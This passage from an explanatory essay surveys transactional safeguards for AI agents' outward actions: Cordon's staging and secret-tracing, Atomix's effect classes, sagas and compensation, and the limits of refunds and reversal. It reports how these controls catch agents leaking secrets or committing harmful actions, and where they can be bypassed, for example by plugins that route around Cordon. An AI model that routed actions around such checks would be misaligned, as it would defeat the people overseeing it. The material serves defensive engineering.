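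A fourth check only compared the object's name in the result with the name in the task. It stopped the agent from acting on the wrong file, but not from repeating an action on the right one. The single-use ticket prevented both errors. Like a share in Fund, it can authorise only one action, however convincing the text the model reads.

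## Can outward actions be held back until the end of a task?

A single-use ticket controls one action, but several calls that each look acceptable can still cause harm together. Staging is the closest thing researchers have built to the ordering rule for a whole agent task. The agent's local changes go into a private copy of its files, and its outward actions wait in a queue. When the agent has finished, a single check covers all the changes and actions, and the harness then releases or discards them all.

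Staging would help prevent the $500 payment from being made twice. The request isn't sent while the model is still choosing actions, so a timeout can't prompt the model to pay again. If the model still proposes the same payment twice, both requests wait in the queue, where a check can compare them before either is sent.

*Semantic transactions*, a Latent Dynamics blog post on agent security, traces the queue to the transactional outbox, a pattern from ordinary software for services that must update their own database and notify another system. The service can't do both in one step, so it saves the outgoing message in the same database transaction as the update and sends the message afterwards.

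### Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats each task as one transaction. In their main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the secret. Cordon handles the task in three phases:

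1. Prepare. The note goes into "shadow state", a private copy of the workspace. The agent can reread its note there, but nobody else sees it yet. The Slack message goes into an "effect outbox" with its destination and an idempotency key. Cordon also records that the log led to the summary and the summary led to the message. The summary counts as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it.
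2. Validate. Cordon checks the local changes, the waiting message and the chain of sources together. In this case it looks for a path from the secret to a channel that has no authority to receive it.
3. Commit or abort. If the task passes, Cordon moves the note into the real workspace and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon discards both and keeps a record for auditors. It can also hold the message until a person approves it.

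Let $W$ and $D$ be a transaction's local writes and deletions, $E$ its outward actions, and $C_t$ the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. The rule for committing transaction $T$ is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

So a transaction can't commit if one of its outward actions has already left. The main check comes later than in a contract. Fund can test its conditions first because its code fixes what a withdrawal will do, whereas nobody knows what an agent's task consists of until the model has chosen the steps. (LogAct checks too, but one action at a time.)

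Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as changing sensitive files or sending out information derived from a secret. Without protection, the agent committed the violation in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed within the folder a sandbox would allow, but Cordon had a count of the pending deletions and discarded them.

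The comparison favours Cordon because its designers wrote the workflows around the kinds of violation its rules define. Each workflow also ran with only one kind of defence, so the result doesn't show what several together would have stopped. The risks tested were leaks and damage to files, not duplicate payments. On parts of two standard benchmarks, Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success at ordinary tasks (90.0% with it and 87.5% without on one, 100% either way on the other).

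In a separate test, the researchers rolled back five scripted tasks that had gone wrong. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and let the task continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. When Git's cleanup command was added, the task could continue in 12 of 15 trials. These results concern local files, which are easier to undo than outward actions.

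Across the 45 workflows, tasks took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.35 seconds when every risky action was approved, including the wait for approval, and 23.64 seconds when every one was rejected, because rejected tasks ended early. The agent also used about a quarter fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Ordinary tasks don't get these savings because they aren't cut short.

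Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and have effects it can observe. If a plugin sends messages by a route that Cordon doesn't control, Cordon can block the plugin or record the problem, but it can't hold back the messages.

### When the next step needs the reply

Nothing in the outage example depends on Slack's reply, but many outward actions return information the agent needs for its next step. An agent may need a flight's confirmed arrival time before it can choose a hotel, or a payment reference before it can email the supplier. That reference doesn't exist while the payment is waiting in the queue. Chen and colleagues don't describe what the agent receives in place of the missing reply, so it is unclear how Cordon would handle such a task.

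Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold back fewer actions. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool that classifies its effects, and the class determines when the tool runs:

| Kind of action | Example | When it runs | What the agent receives | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps for a fee | Hotel booking | Immediately | The real confirmation | Atomix cancels it |
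| Bufferable | Change to a local file | On commit | Notice that the change is staged | Atomix drops it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | On commit | Notice that the action is queued | Atomix drops it |

An agent arranging a trip can therefore book a flight, a hotel and a car with real confirmation numbers while Atomix holds back the email to the traveller. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email. However, the hotel receives a booking that may later be cancelled, and it may charge for the cancellation.

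Holding back an irreversible action doesn't help when the agent needs the reply to it. For example, a notice that a bank transfer is queued contains no payment reference. The developer would have to end the transaction there, let the transfer go out, and start a new transaction. Atomix allows for this, since its transactions usually cover one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole long task. But if a later phase fails, Atomix can no longer drop the transfer.

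Atomix also has an optional class for payment services that accept idempotency keys. These payments run immediately, like bookings, but have no compensating action, so the supplier keeps the $500 if the transaction aborts.

Holding an action back gives the facts more time to change. Atomix therefore numbers its transactions and makes each wait for earlier work on the same resources. If $e(T)$ is the transaction's number and $\text{frontier}(r)$ shows how far earlier work on resource $r$ has finished, $T$ can commit only when

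$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T)$$

for every resource it has read or changed. Atomix also aborts and retries a transaction if something it read has since changed. In a test where four agents tried to cancel or modify the same orders, this prevented all conflicting changes in 100 runs. Without transactions, there were about five per run.

To test the queue, Mohammadi and colleagues made tasks fail in five ways before an email should have gone out. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails and all 500 emails from matching tasks that succeeded. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400 of the invalid emails. Atomix sent 300 invalid emails when the researchers deliberately misclassified email, so the protection depends heavily on the developer's labels.

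### When a released action fails

Staging delays an outward request, but the request can still time out once it is sent. Before committing, Cordon saves a list of the local changes and waiting actions. After a crash, it resends an action it had already sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it marks the action for audit or compensation. For a payment without an idempotency key, finding no charge would be weak evidence, because the charge could still go through after the check.

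Cordon also handles local changes and outward actions separately once a transaction commits. If the agent writes a note saying that the engineers have been notified and the Slack message then fails, the note may already be in the real workspace. In a smart contract, a revert would undo a record written too early.

Releasing several irreversible actions can also fail partway. Atomix sends them one after another, so the payment may go out and the email to the supplier may then fail. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and reports which actions went out. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no program above the tools can prevent this. The outside services would have to support a joint commit, and ordinary mail servers and web services generally don't.

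Fault tests give some idea of how much the whole Atomix system helps. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks per condition, and a run counted as clean only if it succeeded without duplicates or leftover effects. When 10% of calls took effect but lost their replies, 63% of runs were clean with Atomix and 30% without it. When the fault was duplicate delivery, 67% were clean with Atomix and 73% without it, so Atomix gave no visible advantage. At a mixed fault rate of 30%, 57% of runs were clean with Atomix, about the same as the 53% achieved by restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task.

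Atomix's prototype also has the weakness of recording actions before running them. When the researchers killed it after it logged an action as pending but before the action ran, the action was lost in all 50 trials. Killing it after the action ran caused no losses or duplicates. These were small tests on one machine, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once execution across several machines.

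### Making up for an action

Actions that run immediately need compensation, meaning a second action that makes up for the first. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt an idea from 1987 called a saga, which divides a long operation into steps and pairs each step $T_i$ with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything before it, in reverse order:

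$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

SagaLLM's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, SagaLLM cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight, paying any fees. It then replans the affected part of the trip.

The sequence contains no $C_j$, because a saga assumes that a failed step has had no effect. A booking that fails because the hotel is full fits that assumption, but a payment that times out may not. If the supplier received the $500 and only the reply was lost, the system would cancel everything except the payment. Issuing a refund too wouldn't be safe, because the payment might not have happened or might still be processing.

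In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models scheduling problems, including a family dinner and a wedding, and changed the circumstances partway through. After a traffic alert, DeepSeek R1 told a driver to set out for the airport even though he had already arrived under its earlier plan. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM avoided such mistakes by keeping completed actions in a record outside the model. However, they describe results for only a few schedules. The tests involved no payments, and undoing a step meant changing a plan.

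Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, criticize SagaLLM for relying on a model to write the workflow's code and to find the compensating actions and their inputs. In their system, ordinary code logs each tool call as pending before executing it. When a call fails, the code retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates the logged actions in reverse order. On complex problems, this was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and token use than having a model plan the recovery.

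Retrying first is risky after a timeout, as Li found with a harness that retried automatically. RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. RAC would therefore treat an email tool with no way to recall a message as having no side effects, and its emails would stay sent.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, define a transaction as a series of steps that commits only if the task's conditions hold. If they don't hold, the system must undo the effects or compensate for them. They built a data-analysis agent that checks each piece of work before adding it to a shared workspace and keeps failed attempts out of both the workspace and the model's memory.

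The agent scored 74.6% on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same Qwen model. On one group of tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts were left in place. But these tasks took place inside a workspace, so the results support rollback and don't test compensation. Hiding failed attempts could be harmful in a payment task, because the model would have no record of a payment made during an attempt that later failed.

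A compensating action is usually another outward request, so it can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian, a system that replays compensating actions, relies on those actions existing and succeeding. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 provided any rollback and that none measured recovery.

Some designers therefore plan for recovery before acting. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence in advance, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit permission for any action that can't be compensated. Latent Dynamics explains that saga designers also put steps that can be compensated before the irreversible one, and follow it only with steps that will eventually succeed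 if retried. For the trip, that means making the bookings that might fail before sending a payment that nobody can recall.

### Why a refund is not a revert

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the agent must be able to restore it without anybody else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A contract's revert meets these requirements within the blockchain, but refunds and recalled emails usually don't:

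| Requirement | Revert in a contract | Refund of a duplicate $500 | Recalled email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of the earlier state | Yes | Possibly, in the company's accounts | Possibly, in the mailbox |
| No help needed | Yes, it is automatic | Usually not, the supplier or payment service must return the money | Depends on the mail system |
| No outsider affected | Yes, it also undoes what other contracts did during the call | No, the supplier received the money and may have spent it | No, if anybody has read it |

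Both balances may look right after the refund, but the company was without the $500 in the meantime, and another payment may have failed as a result. Recalling an email undoes even less, because anyone who has read it still knows what it said.

Restoring the old state can cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case where an agent edited a file and another person later worked in it. Putting back the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work. A method that merged the versions kept changes to separate paragraphs and flagged overlapping changes for a decision. A smart contract revert avoids this problem because it removes the changes before any later transaction can build on them.

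Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that did more than read data, they put only 31 in the class whose effects can be exactly reversed and 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and the researcher rated most of the others less reversible.

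### Are ordinary transaction methods enough?

Mohammadi and colleagues' own results are good evidence for ordinary methods such as try-confirm-cancel, in which a service reserves something, then confirms or cancels the reservation. If the service supports this, an agent can get a real reply before the action is final. Once the researchers had written the necessary code for the email tool, try-confirm-cancel also kept all 500 invalid emails from being sent. So did a combination of locks, a write-ahead log and rollback.

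On a harder test with faults, competing agents and emails, 84% of runs with Atomix were clean at the lower fault rate, compared with 79% to 82% for three older methods. These differences could be due to chance. Atomix's advantage was mainly convenience. Each tool needed about 17 lines of code, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel, and agents didn't have to wait for a lock on the whole workflow.

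Perera and colleagues object to recovery code written for a fixed sequence of steps, much as Balakrishnan and colleagues object to workflow engines. But RAC's own recovery method, reading a log backwards, is an old one. The developer has to supply a compensating action for each tool but doesn't have to predict the order in which the model will use the tools.

There is a stronger case for adding a check before a transaction commits, because every step can succeed even when the model chose the wrong steps. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that were technically sound but shouldn't have gone ahead, and it committed all 22. After they added a check on the content, it committed none. One way to build such a check is to use Cordon's record of sources, which can catch a secret even if the model has paraphrased it. The record would be less useful if the model misread an amount.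 If the model queues a $5,000 payment to an approved supplier instead of $500, the account and recipient are both correct, so the check also has to compare the amount with the invoice.
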